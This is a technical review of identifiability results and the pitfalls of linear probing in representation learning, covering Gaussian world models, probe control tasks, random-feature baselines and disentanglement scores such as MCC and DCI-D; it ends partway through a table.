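Hermite polynomials let us divide the variance of a coordinate by degree. For one variable they begin with z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and for several variables they include products such as z₁z₂. Under a Gaussian distribution they are uncorrelated with one another, and any function with finite variance is a weighted sum of them. The coordinate's variance therefore splits into a linear share w₁, a quadratic share w₂, a cubic share w₃ and so on, which add up to 1.

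Higher-degree parts fade faster as the state drifts. Averaging over the noise, the expected next value of the quadratic polynomial is

E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

One step shrinks it by ρ², whereas it shrinks z only by ρ. In general, a part of degree d shrinks by ρ to the power d, and parts of different degrees do not correlate across the step. The coordinate's correlation is then

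w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

This is a weighted average of ρ and smaller numbers, so it equals ρ only if w₁ is 1, and any nonlinearity lowers the correlation. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9. A feature with 80 per cent of its variance in the linear part and 20 per cent in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882.

The same sum rules out the twisted coordinates. Less than 1 per cent of their variance is linear, and none is quadratic, because the twist turns opposite points by the same angle. The rest is cubic or higher, so with ρ = 0.9 their correlation is at most about 0.73.

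At the optimum every coordinate is a linear function of z, so h(z) = Qz for some matrix Q. The coordinates must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, which makes Q a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. All such matrices give the same loss, 2(1 − ρ)N. A linear probe should recover every latent variable perfectly, but each coordinate of h(z) may mix several latent variables. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker, but assumed standard background results.

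This remaining freedom is harmless in some uses. For example, a planner that moves the arm towards a goal by reducing squared distance in the latent space will choose the same actions in the rotated space, because rotations preserve distances.

### Near-optimal training and other worlds

For training that stops short of the optimum, Klindt and colleagues measure the shortfall with two numbers. The alignment gap δ is the excess of the distance term over the lowest value possible for a representation with the same total variance. The whitening error ε measures how far the representation's covariance matrix is from the identity. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), there is a rotation or reflection Q for which

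E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, D is 0.1 and the bound on the total error over all coordinates is 0.11. The two-joint arm's standardised angles have a total variance of 2, so the bound guarantees that linear probes have an average R² of at least 0.945.

The same gap at ρ = 0.99 would give a bound of about 1.74, which guarantees almost nothing. When successive states are nearly identical, both linear and nonlinear features change very little, so a large nonlinearity can accompany a small difference in loss. However, the lowest possible loss for the arm also falls, from 0.4 to 0.04, so a gap of 0.018 would then mean much poorer training. To calculate δ, an experimenter needs to know ρ, a property of the hidden variables. The bound also applies to averages over the whole distribution and gives no estimate of how much data training needs.

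A converse theorem shows why the latent variables have to be Gaussian. It covers worlds in which the variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and move by a deterministic step plus independent noise. If every optimal encoder in such a world is linear, the variables are Gaussian. The reason is that the objective selects the functions of the latent state that change most slowly. For a variable with density p that diffuses at a constant rate K, such a function φ must satisfy

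(K p φ′)′ / p = −λφ

for some positive number λ, where the primes now denote derivatives. If φ is a straight line, az + b, this becomes aK(log p)′ = −λ(az + b). The slope of log p is then linear in z, so log p is a downward parabola and p is Gaussian.

For non-Gaussian distributions, the slowest function of a variable is monotonic but curved, sometimes only slightly. For example, a variable that diffuses between two walls has a uniform distribution, and its slowest function is the rising half of a sine wave. A linear probe would still recover the variable from that function with an R² of 0.986. So a probe can score well even when the Gaussian assumption fails. Klindt and colleagues got much worse recovery when they trained on a controller's recordings, but those data also broke other assumptions, including equal drift rates.

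Unequal drift rates can make the encoder lose a variable altogether. Suppose a slow latent variable has a correlation of 0.9 between successive observations and a fast one has 0.75. The square of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.81, so encoding it scores better on the objective than encoding the fast variable. In an experiment with unequal rates, Klindt and colleagues found that the encoder stored the square of the slow variable instead of the fast one. A linear probe for the fast variable would then find nothing, even though every variable is Gaussian. The encoder avoids this only if the lowest correlation exceeds the square of the highest.

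The Gaussian distribution is also not sufficient by itself because it does not determine how a variable changes over time. A variable can keep a standard Gaussian distribution while flipping its sign at every step whenever it lies between −1 and 1. Its value then does not change slowly, so the proof no longer applies. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the steady drift in their theorem is a modelling choice, although it is the only possible drift for a Gaussian variable that diffuses continuously with constant noise.

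### From a rotation to individual variables

The distribution of the representation does not determine the correct rotation, just as with Gaussian factors in factor analysis. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses how observed quantities depend on each coordinate to find it. Moran and Aragam describe a similar method for linear factor analysis, which requires each factor to have at least two "anchor" features, observed quantities that depend on that factor alone.

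DSReg assumes less than this. Its main assumption is that no two latent variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities. The sets may overlap, and one may contain the other. In the arm images, for example, the pixels showing the upper arm depend only on the shoulder, while those showing the forearm depend on both joints. This gives three links between joints and regions, counting each region once. After a typical rotation, both new coordinates affect both regions, which gives four links. DSReg starts from a representation that is already a rotated copy of the latent state, as LeJEPA can provide, and searches for the further rotation with the fewest links. Zheng and colleagues prove that every solution recovers the individual variables up to order and sign, so MCC should reach 1.

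The proof also assumes that dependencies do not cancel. Suppose the observations come from two tilt sensors instead of a camera. One measures the upper arm's angle, which is the shoulder angle, and the other measures the forearm's angle, which is the sum of the shoulder and elbow angles. There are three links between joints and sensors. Rotating the joint-angle coordinates by 45 degrees makes one new coordinate proportional to that sum. The forearm sensor then depends only on that coordinate, and the upper-arm sensor depends on both new coordinates. There are again three links, so we cannot identify which description uses the joint angles by counting links. Such exact cancellation requires the two angles' effects on a sensor to stay in a fixed ratio in every pose. Zheng and colleagues show that it is exceptional within broad families of smooth observation functions, but simple physical measurements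 like these can produce it.

### Worlds that respond to actions

The LeJEPA theorem covers a world that changes without intervention, but a robot's network should also learn what each action does. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add an action a to the linear Gaussian world, so that the next state from state z is Az + Ba plus noise. An encoder trains together with a predictor that receives the current representation and the action. Their theorem gives separate conditions for recovering the state and the effects of actions.

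A learner can recover the state up to a rotation only if every direction of the state is predictable enough. Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the next state's variance the current state and action explain in each direction. The smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. If the largest is 0.9, the smallest must be above 0.81. Like the condition on drift rates, this requirement is meant to make every linear feature more predictable than any nonlinear one.

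A learner can recover the effects of actions only if the actions vary while the state stays the same. If a controller always issues the same command in the same pose, the data show only their joint effect, and more data will not separate the effect of the state (A) from the effect of the action (B). Zhang and colleagues show that when actions vary only weakly, a predictor with a small training error can have a much larger error for actions the controller would not have chosen, and that this amplification is inversely proportional to the weakest variation. A linear probe for the state would not reveal this error. In a simulator, the experimenter can test for it by resetting the arm to a given pose, issuing an unusual command, and comparing the predicted next state with the true one.

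Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove that actions can also remove the rotation. Their theorem allows nonlinear motion and non-Gaussian variables, but each variable's random disturbance must be independent of the others. It also uses a different objective, which rewards accurate prediction of the next representation's distribution and a spread-out representation. For d latent variables, there must be 2d + 1 actions that alter the motion in sufficiently different ways. Each action determines a vector of 2d numbers, the first and second derivatives of the log density of each variable's next value. Subtracting the first action's vector from each of the others must give linearly independent vectors. Each variable is then recovered separately, up to order and an invertible function, so the appropriate score is MCC on ranks.

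If the noise is Gaussian, this requirement can be met only if some actions change how noisy the motion is. With variance σ², the second derivative is −1/σ² whatever the mean. Actions that only push the joints by different amounts change the mean but not the second derivatives, so the differences cannot be independent. The world studied by Zhang and colleagues has constant noise, so it does not meet the requirement, and their theorem leaves a rotation undetermined. Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem has the same exception for Gaussian variables when only their means change.

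### The same representation on every run, or the true one

All these theorems concern structural identifiability, the match between a representation and the latent state. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines statistical identifiability, which requires only that any two optimal networks have the same representation, up to a stated class of changes and an error ε. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability because, for example, two rotated copies of the true state are also rotated copies of each other, but the reverse is not true. An experimenter can test statistical identifiability without knowing the latent state by training two networks and fitting a map from one's activations to the other's.

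Prediction tasks can provide statistical identifiability. Nelson and colleagues restate a theorem that Roeder, Metz and Kingma published in 2021. It applies to classifiers and to language models, which predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Such a network multiplies its final representation η(x) by a weight vector t(y) for each possible answer y and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The log ratio of the probabilities of answers y and y₀ is then η(x) · (t(y) − t(y₀)). If a second network, η* with weights t*, gives the same probabilities, then

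η(x) · (t(y) − t(y₀)) = η*(x) · (t*(y) − t*(y₀))

for every input and answer. Suppose the representation has D dimensions and there are D answers whose weight differences are linearly independent in each network. The D equations then determine η(x) as a fixed invertible linear map of η*(x). A linear regression from one network's activations to the other's should have an R² of 1.

This does not contradict the fibre argument of the last section. If the head ignores a coordinate, that coordinate has a weight of zero for every answer, so the weight differences cannot span all D dimensions and the theorem does not apply. According to Nelson and colleagues, Marconato and colleagues later extended the result to networks with different numbers of dimensions, for which the linear relation holds on a subspace of the activations.

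The theorem applies only when two networks' predictions match exactly. If the weights for some direction are tiny, the networks can differ greatly in that direction and still give nearly the same probabilities. Nelson and colleagues cite work by Nielsen and colleagues showing that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how much two models' predictions differ, does not guarantee similar representations.

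Nelson and colleagues prove that an earlier layer, which feeds into the output nonlinearly, is approximately identifiable up to a rotation, reflection and shift if the outputs are identifiable and the rest of the network changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The error is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is 0.14 when L is 0.01. The distance condition is hard to test, and a head that discards information violates it. Where it holds, linear ICA can remove most of the remaining rotation so that runs agree coordinate by coordinate, unless the activations are Gaussian. Agreement with the true latent variables requires a similar assumption about the mixing function, which is a property of the world rather than the network.

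Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make a structural claim about language models by adding a model of how text arises. In it, a set of discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the context x and the next token. Different concepts may produce the same text, so the mapping need not be invertible. Under their conditions, the final representation is approximately

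A [log p(c | x)] + b

where the square brackets contain one entry for each combination c of concept values. The approximation requires the context and next token together to leave little doubt about the concepts. It also requires diverse token weights, as in the theorem by Roeder and colleagues, and two conditions that limit how much the probabilities of the concepts change from one token to another.

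The representation therefore reflects how strongly the context supports a concept. If a review is 90 per cent likely to be positive, the log odds are 2.2, and if it is 99 per cent likely, they are 4.6. A logistic probe suits this representation because it predicts log odds as a linear function of the activations. On synthetic text, where the experimenter can calculate the true probabilities, linear regression on the log probabilities is a more direct test.

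Even if the theorem holds exactly, such a probe may not recover everything, because the matrix A maps log probabilities to activations and the probe has to invert that map. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, far more than the number of dimensions in a typical language model's representation, so A cannot preserve all their log probabilities separately. Liu, Gong and colleagues' result for single concepts also assumes that the context alone almost determines the concepts, so a probe's failure on an ambiguous context is not good evidence against the theorem.

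## How a probe can succeed when the variable is not encoded

A probe can score well on a variable that the network has learned nothing about. It may read a correlated variable instead, in which case the representation does not encode the target variable. The probe may also be powerful enough to compute the variable from the activations, or the activations may contain so many different functions of the input that some weighted sum of them approximates almost any variable. In these last two cases, the representation does vary with the target variable, but only because it preserves information about the input, as an untrained network or the raw input image would.

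### A correlated variable stands in

Suppose two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a representation contains only z₁. The best linear probe for z₂ predicts 0.9z₁. Its error, z₂ − 0.9z₁, has a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so R² is 0.81 on held-out data from the same source. If the experimenter makes the two variables independent and keeps the same probe, the variance of the error rises to 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and R² falls to −0.81. If the experimenter refits the probe on the independent data, the weight on z₁ and R² both fall to 0.

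Refitting matters because a frozen probe can also fail when the variable is encoded. Suppose a second representation contains z₁ and a copy of z₂ with added noise of variance 0.19. On the correlated data, the best probe weights z₁ by 0.45 and the noisy copy by 0.5.

| Representation | R² on correlated data | R² on independent data, frozen probe | R² on independent data, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
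| z₁ only | 0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| z₁ and a noisy copy of z₂ | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The frozen probe's lower score in the second row shows that it relied partly on z₁. Only the refitted probe's score shows that the representation contains z₂.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, produced the first row's pattern in text classifiers. They trained classifiers on data designed to keep a particular concept out of the representation, then trained probes for that concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's main task in the probe's data, the probe was about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose as they increased the correlation, although the concept was still absent from the representation.

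They also prove that a probe may use a correlated feature it does not need. The proof concerns maximum-margin probes, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose some positive examples have a concept feature of 1 and a correlated feature of 1, others have values of 3 and −1, and the negative examples have the same values with the signs reversed. The concept feature alone classifies every example correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both features equally widens the margin to 1.41, so the probe uses both.

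This also undermines amnesic probing, which tests whether a network uses a property by removing it, because the method relies on a probe to find what to remove. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, classifiers that did not use the concept fell to chance accuracy after repeated removal, except when the concept and the main task were uncorrelated. The probes had relied on the main task's features, so the procedure removed those as well.

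Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can detect a concept without being trained on examples of it. For each of 148 concepts, they trained an ordinary probe on a standard image classifier and collected 50 images that the probe wrongly identified as containing the concept. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without the concept. On average, the second probes detected the real concepts with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The false positives may carry some information about the concept, since a cow mistaken for a horse may share real features of horses, so correlates don't necessarily account for nearly all of the ordinary probes' success.

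In the worked example, an experimenter who knows the true state can detect that z₁ is standing in for z₂. They can train a linear probe for z₂ − 0.9z₁, the part of z₂ that z₁ does not predict. This probe will score 0 if the representation contains only z₁. The part left to predict shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. At exactly 1 it disappears, and the experimenter has to vary the two variables independently. The method also works only for correlates that someone has recorded.

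A similar control works for one known correlate that the experimenter cannot vary. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes therefore train on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves only the link between position and success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored an average of 0.28 higher than the controls in one model and 0.26 higher in another.

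Varying the latent state independently also removes correlations with variables that were not recorded. If an experimenter turns the robot arm's elbow at random, the elbow angle loses its correlation with everything except its own consequences, such as the forearm's shadow. But this can produce poses outside the network's training data. A network trained only on coordinated movements may process those poses badly, so a score of 0 from a probe refitted on them is weaker evidence about what the network encodes in familiar poses.

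### The probe does the computing

Suppose the activations store two yes-or-no variables separately, and an experimenter probes for whether the two are equal. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, but a probe with a small hidden layer can get all four. The probe's hidden layer computes the comparison, which the network being probed may never have done.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on activations from the language model ELMo to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.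 A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. The large probe can also memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

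In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the distinction between a probe that reads a variable and one that learns the task. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle the sentence can be reconstructed from them. The activations of any such network therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would tell us only about the language, not the network. They also objected that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, so selecting probes for selectivity favours ones that memorise badly, even though memory is a large part of knowing a language.

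A control function, an alternative to a control task, replaces the activations with something simpler to measure how much information is lost. One study compared the language model BERT with a table that gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was less than 9 per cent of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the gain was at most 12 per cent. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that control tasks and control functions make very similar errors when both use the same loss.

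Another objection is that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same kind of linear probe reached 71.2 per cent accuracy on random tags with ELMo's first layer, 65.2 with its second, and 75.7 with an untrained network, in which word identity is easier to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a new type of probe that reached 74.5 per cent on random tags. The probe ranked last in the study on selectivity, which contradicted the study's other evidence.

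These criticisms leave open how easily a probe can extract the variable, which Pimentel and colleagues suggested as a better subject for research. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by the number of bits needed to send the tags to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits 0.1 per cent of the tags directly. Both sides train the same probe on them, use its predictions to compress the next batch, and repeat until they reach the last tag. A tag to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a probe that learns from few examples keeps the total low.

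For ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits to transmit and the random tags 515, although the accuracies were close, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. For the word vectors that feed into this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the real tags took 173 kilobits and the random tags 302. Description length therefore captures a difference that accuracy can hide or reverse. It does not show whether a probe relies on a correlate of the variable, because a close correlate also allows the variable to be transmitted in few bits.

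Many recent studies shuffle labels instead of assigning a random one to each word, but shuffling does not measure the probe's capacity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on networks that track a known state, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The probes for this task were right at least 99.97 per cent of the time. With labels shuffled across sequences, accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent. Any probe, however powerful, should score at chance here, because memorising random labels does not help with new sequences. A probe can learn Hewitt and Liang's random tags only because the same words recur in the test data. A shuffled-label control can still expose mistakes such as test examples leaking into the training data.

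*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes the control task as assigning random labels to inputs, and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. The correlated variables are a counterexample. If the representation contains only z₁, a probe for z₂ has an R² of 0.81 and a probe for shuffled values of z₂ has an R² of about 0, so selectivity is about 0.81 even though z₂ is not encoded.

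*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes probes that pass a shuffled-label control but fail an untrained-network control. The probes predict the results of comparisons between numbers from the activations of Pythia, a family of language models. With shuffled labels, they score below 0.56, close to guessing. With real labels, they score 0.86 to 0.89 even before the model has had any training. The study attributes these high scores to the probes learning a value for each number from its token. The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers in them had appeared in the probes' training data.

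Varying the latent state independently does not expose a probe that computes the variable itself. If the probe correctly calculates the elbow angle from pixels that the network has merely preserved, it will continue to do so however the joints move. Testing the probe on values missing from its training data can expose memorisation, but the more general control, which Li and colleagues require, is to train a probe of the same type on the raw input. Knowing the true state is enough to run this control. If the input probe does as well as the one trained on activations, the activation probe's success shows only that the network preserved the information.

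### Random features are linearly readable

A linear probe can compute only simple functions, but it may still succeed on a network that has learned nothing, because even an untrained network can transform the input into a form the probe can read. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) describes linear probes trained on the activations of a network that designs molecules. The probes could read properties such as polarity and drug-likeness. They did essentially as well on a network with the same architecture and random weights, and the score for drug-likeness differed by less than 0.005. The information came from the atoms and bonds in the input and from the way the architecture combined them.

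*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes random networks as a standard null hypothesis for interpretability. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistical methods found "activity" related to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar false positive in which a probe on a language model with random weights predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It also suggests other null hypotheses for locating the source of a result, such as a network with only one block randomised or a partly trained network.

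The theory of random features explains why this happens. Let ψ_ω(x) be a function of the observation with random parameters ω, such as a unit in an untrained network. Many latent variables are smooth enough functions of the observation to be written as a weighted average over all possible random features, which a sample of d features can approximate:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)] ≈ (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ) ψ_ωᵢ(x)

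The sum on the right is a linear probe with weights β(ωᵢ)/d. As with any sample average, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Linear probes can therefore recover every such variable from a random, untrained network if it is wide enough.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use this result to set out two hypotheses that both predict a high probe score. Under the first, the network is a "linear world model", and the latent variables linearly explain most of the variance in its activations. Under the second, it is a rich feature map, or "kernel machine", in which the latent variables are linearly readable but account for little of the variance. In an extreme example, a representation consists of k latent variables and M additional independent coordinates, all with unit variance. A linear probe has an R² of 1, but the latent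 variables account for only k/(k + M) of the variance, which is 2 per cent when k = 2 and M = 98.

They propose three tests to distinguish the hypotheses:

- **Reverse prediction** predicts the activations from the latent variables, as in the arm experiment by Klindt and colleagues. With r independent latent variables, its R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the activations' r leading principal components, the directions along which they vary most. That ceiling makes it possible to compare networks.
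- **Spectral concentration** rescales those r components to equal variance and measures how much of them, on average, is linear in the latent variables. It indicates whether the latent variables occupy the leading directions, regardless of how much variance those directions carry.
- **Performance on new distributions** trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different range of values or a different visual style.

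The tests were first tried in a simulation with two independent latent variables spread evenly over a square. A random Fourier map, a fixed set of 256 cosines with random frequencies and phases, turned these variables into observations. The observations were the input to a small nonlinear network, which was either left untrained or trained to output the latent variables. Some of the trained networks used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives approximate results for networks 1,024 units wide.

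| Network | R² of linear probe | R² of reverse prediction | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.71 |

The untrained networks needed only about 100 units for linear probes to score close to 1. Reverse prediction separated them from the trained networks at every width, but the other two tests became less decisive as the networks grew. Spectral concentration in the untrained networks rose from 0.16 at 4 units to 0.71 at 1,024. In the third test, probes were trained on latent states near the centre of the square and tested on those further out. At large widths, the untrained networks scored almost as well on this test as the trained ones. Since real networks are wide, this is a reason to give most weight to reverse prediction.

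Weight decay affected how the trained networks encoded the latent variables, even though all of them output the variables equally well. Reading a variable from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so penalising large weights pushes the variables into directions with more variance. Most pretrained networks have no comparable pressure to encode an experimenter's chosen variables this way.

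### Pretrained image networks on SVG-World

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested pretrained image networks on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. The latent state includes twelve position coordinates, sampled independently, so no coordinate can be predicted from the others. The main network was DINOv3, which was trained on unlabeled images and represents each image with 768 activations. The table averages results over two drawing styles, one underwater and one Western.

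| Source of the features | R² of linear probe | R² of reverse prediction | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Raw pixels, 32 × 32 image | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

The trained network scores well above the untrained one on reverse prediction, but far below a linear world model. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the trained network lies between their two hypotheses. They tested six vision transformers, a common type of image network, and each scored 0.145 to 0.235 higher on reverse prediction than its untrained version.

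A linear probe recovers the positions more accurately from the raw pixels of a shrunken image than from DINOv3, and reverse prediction gives similar scores for both. Training moved the network far from its random starting point, but on these measures it is no closer to a linear world model than the images are. By the standard of Li and colleagues, the probe's success here would not be evidence of a learned world model.

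Transfer between the drawing styles is better evidence that training contributed something. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one style and tested them on the other, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for trained DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained version. Without rescaling, the predictions were useless as estimates of position, with an R² as low as −58.8, but rescaling raised R² to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Training made little difference to transfer for CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, with a correlation across styles of 0.34 for the trained version and 0.31 for the untrained one.

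The result of the untrained control depends on how the experimenter fits the probe. The probe's R² on the untrained network was 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 when cross-validation chose the penalty. Untrained activations vary much less than trained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty suppresses those weights. A control probe with badly chosen settings can therefore make it look as if training taught the network more than it did.

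A network can also get a high reverse score without having learned anything. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, reverse prediction scored 0.61 for untrained DINOv3 and 0.09 for the trained version. Position and size account for much of the variation between pixels in these images, so a random network whose representation stays close to its input can score well. The score also depends on how the experimenter encodes the variables as numbers. In two of six comparisons on simple image datasets, changing the encoding reversed which network scored higher.

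A low reverse score also does not show that a variable is absent. A general-purpose network has to represent many things besides twelve positions. Within the DINOv3 family, the positions can be linearly decoded more accurately from the larger networks, yet they account for less of those networks' variance. The reverse score also underrates variables that the network stores along curves or in directions with little variance. Under superposition, even a linear probe may miss a feature that is present.

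Comparing a trained network with an untrained one requires only the true value of the variable being probed. Reverse prediction requires all the latent variables of interest, because any that are left out add to the unexplained variance. Varying those variables independently rules out correlates but does not detect a random feature map, because a linear probe can read each variable from such a map across the range the probe was trained on. Testing the probe on a new range or drawing style works better, although in the simulation even this stopped working well once the networks were wide.

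### Applications that only need decodability

A common defence of probing is that some applications need only an accurate prediction. A company may want a warning that a language model is about to refuse a request, and any signal that reliably accompanies refusal will do. This holds even if the model doesn't use the signal, like the coordinate in the earlier example that the network stores but never uses. In their position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods have had practical successes, such as extracting chess concepts from a network that helped grandmasters improve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly endorses judging an explanation by how well it answers the questions it is meant to answer.

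This defence works as long as the probe is used under the conditions in which it was tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal assumptions are useful because they specify when a success should carry over to new conditions. In the worked example, a warning system that estimates z₂ from z₁ is fairly accurate while the two are correlated. If an engineer replaces the controller and the variables become independent, R² falls to −0.81, which is worse than always predicting the average value of z₂. High accuracy on past data does not show whether this will happen. The risk is greatest when someone has a reason to break the correlation, for instance to avoid setting off an alarm.

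The defence does not cover interventions on the network's activations. An experimenter who tries to raise z₂ by adding the probe's direction to activations that contain only z₁ will raise z₁ and leave z₂ unchanged, even on data where the probe is accurate. Kutluozen and colleagues expect, but have not tested, that interventions in rich feature maps will fail more subtly, working on familiar inputs but getting worse on new combinations and distributions.

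In SVG-World, a linear model predicts the positions of people and animals more accurately from the shrunken images than from DINOv3's activations. Someone who needs only accurate predictions may therefore not need the network.

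## Tests on representations whose contents are known by construction

If a trained network scores poorly against the true joint angles of the robot arm, it may have failed to recover the angles, or it may have recovered them in a form that the score does not detect. The true angles alone cannot show which happened, because they describe the arm and not the network. To test the score itself, an experimenter can write the representation by hand, for example by setting one activation to 0.8 times the shoulder angle plus 0.6 times the elbow angle, and check whether the score is correct for that representation. Researchers can test methods for explaining a network's computations in a similar way, by giving a network weights that carry out a known program.

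### How MCC and DCI-D work

To calculate the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), an experimenter records latent variables and activations across many samples and computes the absolute correlation between every variable and every activation. An algorithm then pairs each variable with a different activation so that the total correlation is as large as possible, and MCC is the average correlation of these pairs. MCC is 1 only if each paired activation is a linear function of its variable or, when the experimenter uses rank correlations, a strictly increasing or decreasing function of it.

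DCI disentanglement (DCI-D) uses predictors that estimate each latent variable from all the activations. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of activation i for predicting variable j, such as the absolute size of its weight in a linear regression. Dividing by the activation's total importance gives shares pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. Each activation then has a score

Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d, where H(pᵢ) = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

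An activation's score is 1 if it matters for only one variable and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. DCI-D averages these scores, giving more weight to activations with more total importance. It can still be high when activations are reordered or rescaled, when several activations encode one variable and, if the predictors are nonlinear, when activations are related to the variables by curves.

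The two scores can differ widely. For example, suppose two activations are 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ and −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent and have equal spread. In the linear regressions, the first activation has weights of 0.8 for z₁ and 0.6 for z₂, so its shares are 0.57 and 0.43 and its score is 0.015. The second activation has the same score, so DCI-D is 0.015, although MCC is 0.80 and a linear probe's R² is 1, as in the arm example.

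Researchers often report just one score. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA and found that 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI.

### The resistor circuit and the choice of variables

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on representations that they built from formulas, so training could not affect the results. They illustrate the possible relations between latent variables with the electrical circuit mentioned at the start, which has an ambient temperature T, a resistance R, a current I and a voltage V. Two laws connect them:

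R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α measures how strongly resistance depends on temperature. As before, only two of the four quantities can vary freely.

The circuit illustrates each kind of data in the study. Temperature and current are independent if separate sources set them. A thermostat can make them correlated, though neither determines the other. Resistance is redundant given temperature, and voltage is redundant given current and resistance.

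A representation that contains only T and I has therefore lost no information, but an experimenter whose list has all four quantities may conclude that half are missing. A network that tracks voltage is not wrong either, even though voltage follows from the other quantities. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on the purpose and that nobody can determine it from the representation. Any score against the latent state therefore depends on which quantities someone chose to list.

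### Four requirements for a score

Joshi and colleagues set four requirements for a score, and no score met all of them. Correlation between the latent variables should not affect the score if the encoder stays the same. The score should be 1 when the representation contains every freely varying variable and lower when one is missing. Extra activations should not change the score if the representation still recovers the same variables up to the same class of maps. A representation made of random numbers should score about 0.

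| Requirement | MCC | DCI-D | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by correlation | Fails: up to 0.97 for a mixed representation | Partly: near 0 for mixed representations | Passes |
| Lower only when information is missing | Fails: 1.0 with one of ten variables left | Partly | Partly |
| Unaffected by extra activations | Fails: falls from 0.85 to 0.65 in one case | Fails: rises from 0.42 to 0.80 in one case | Fails in one nonlinear case |
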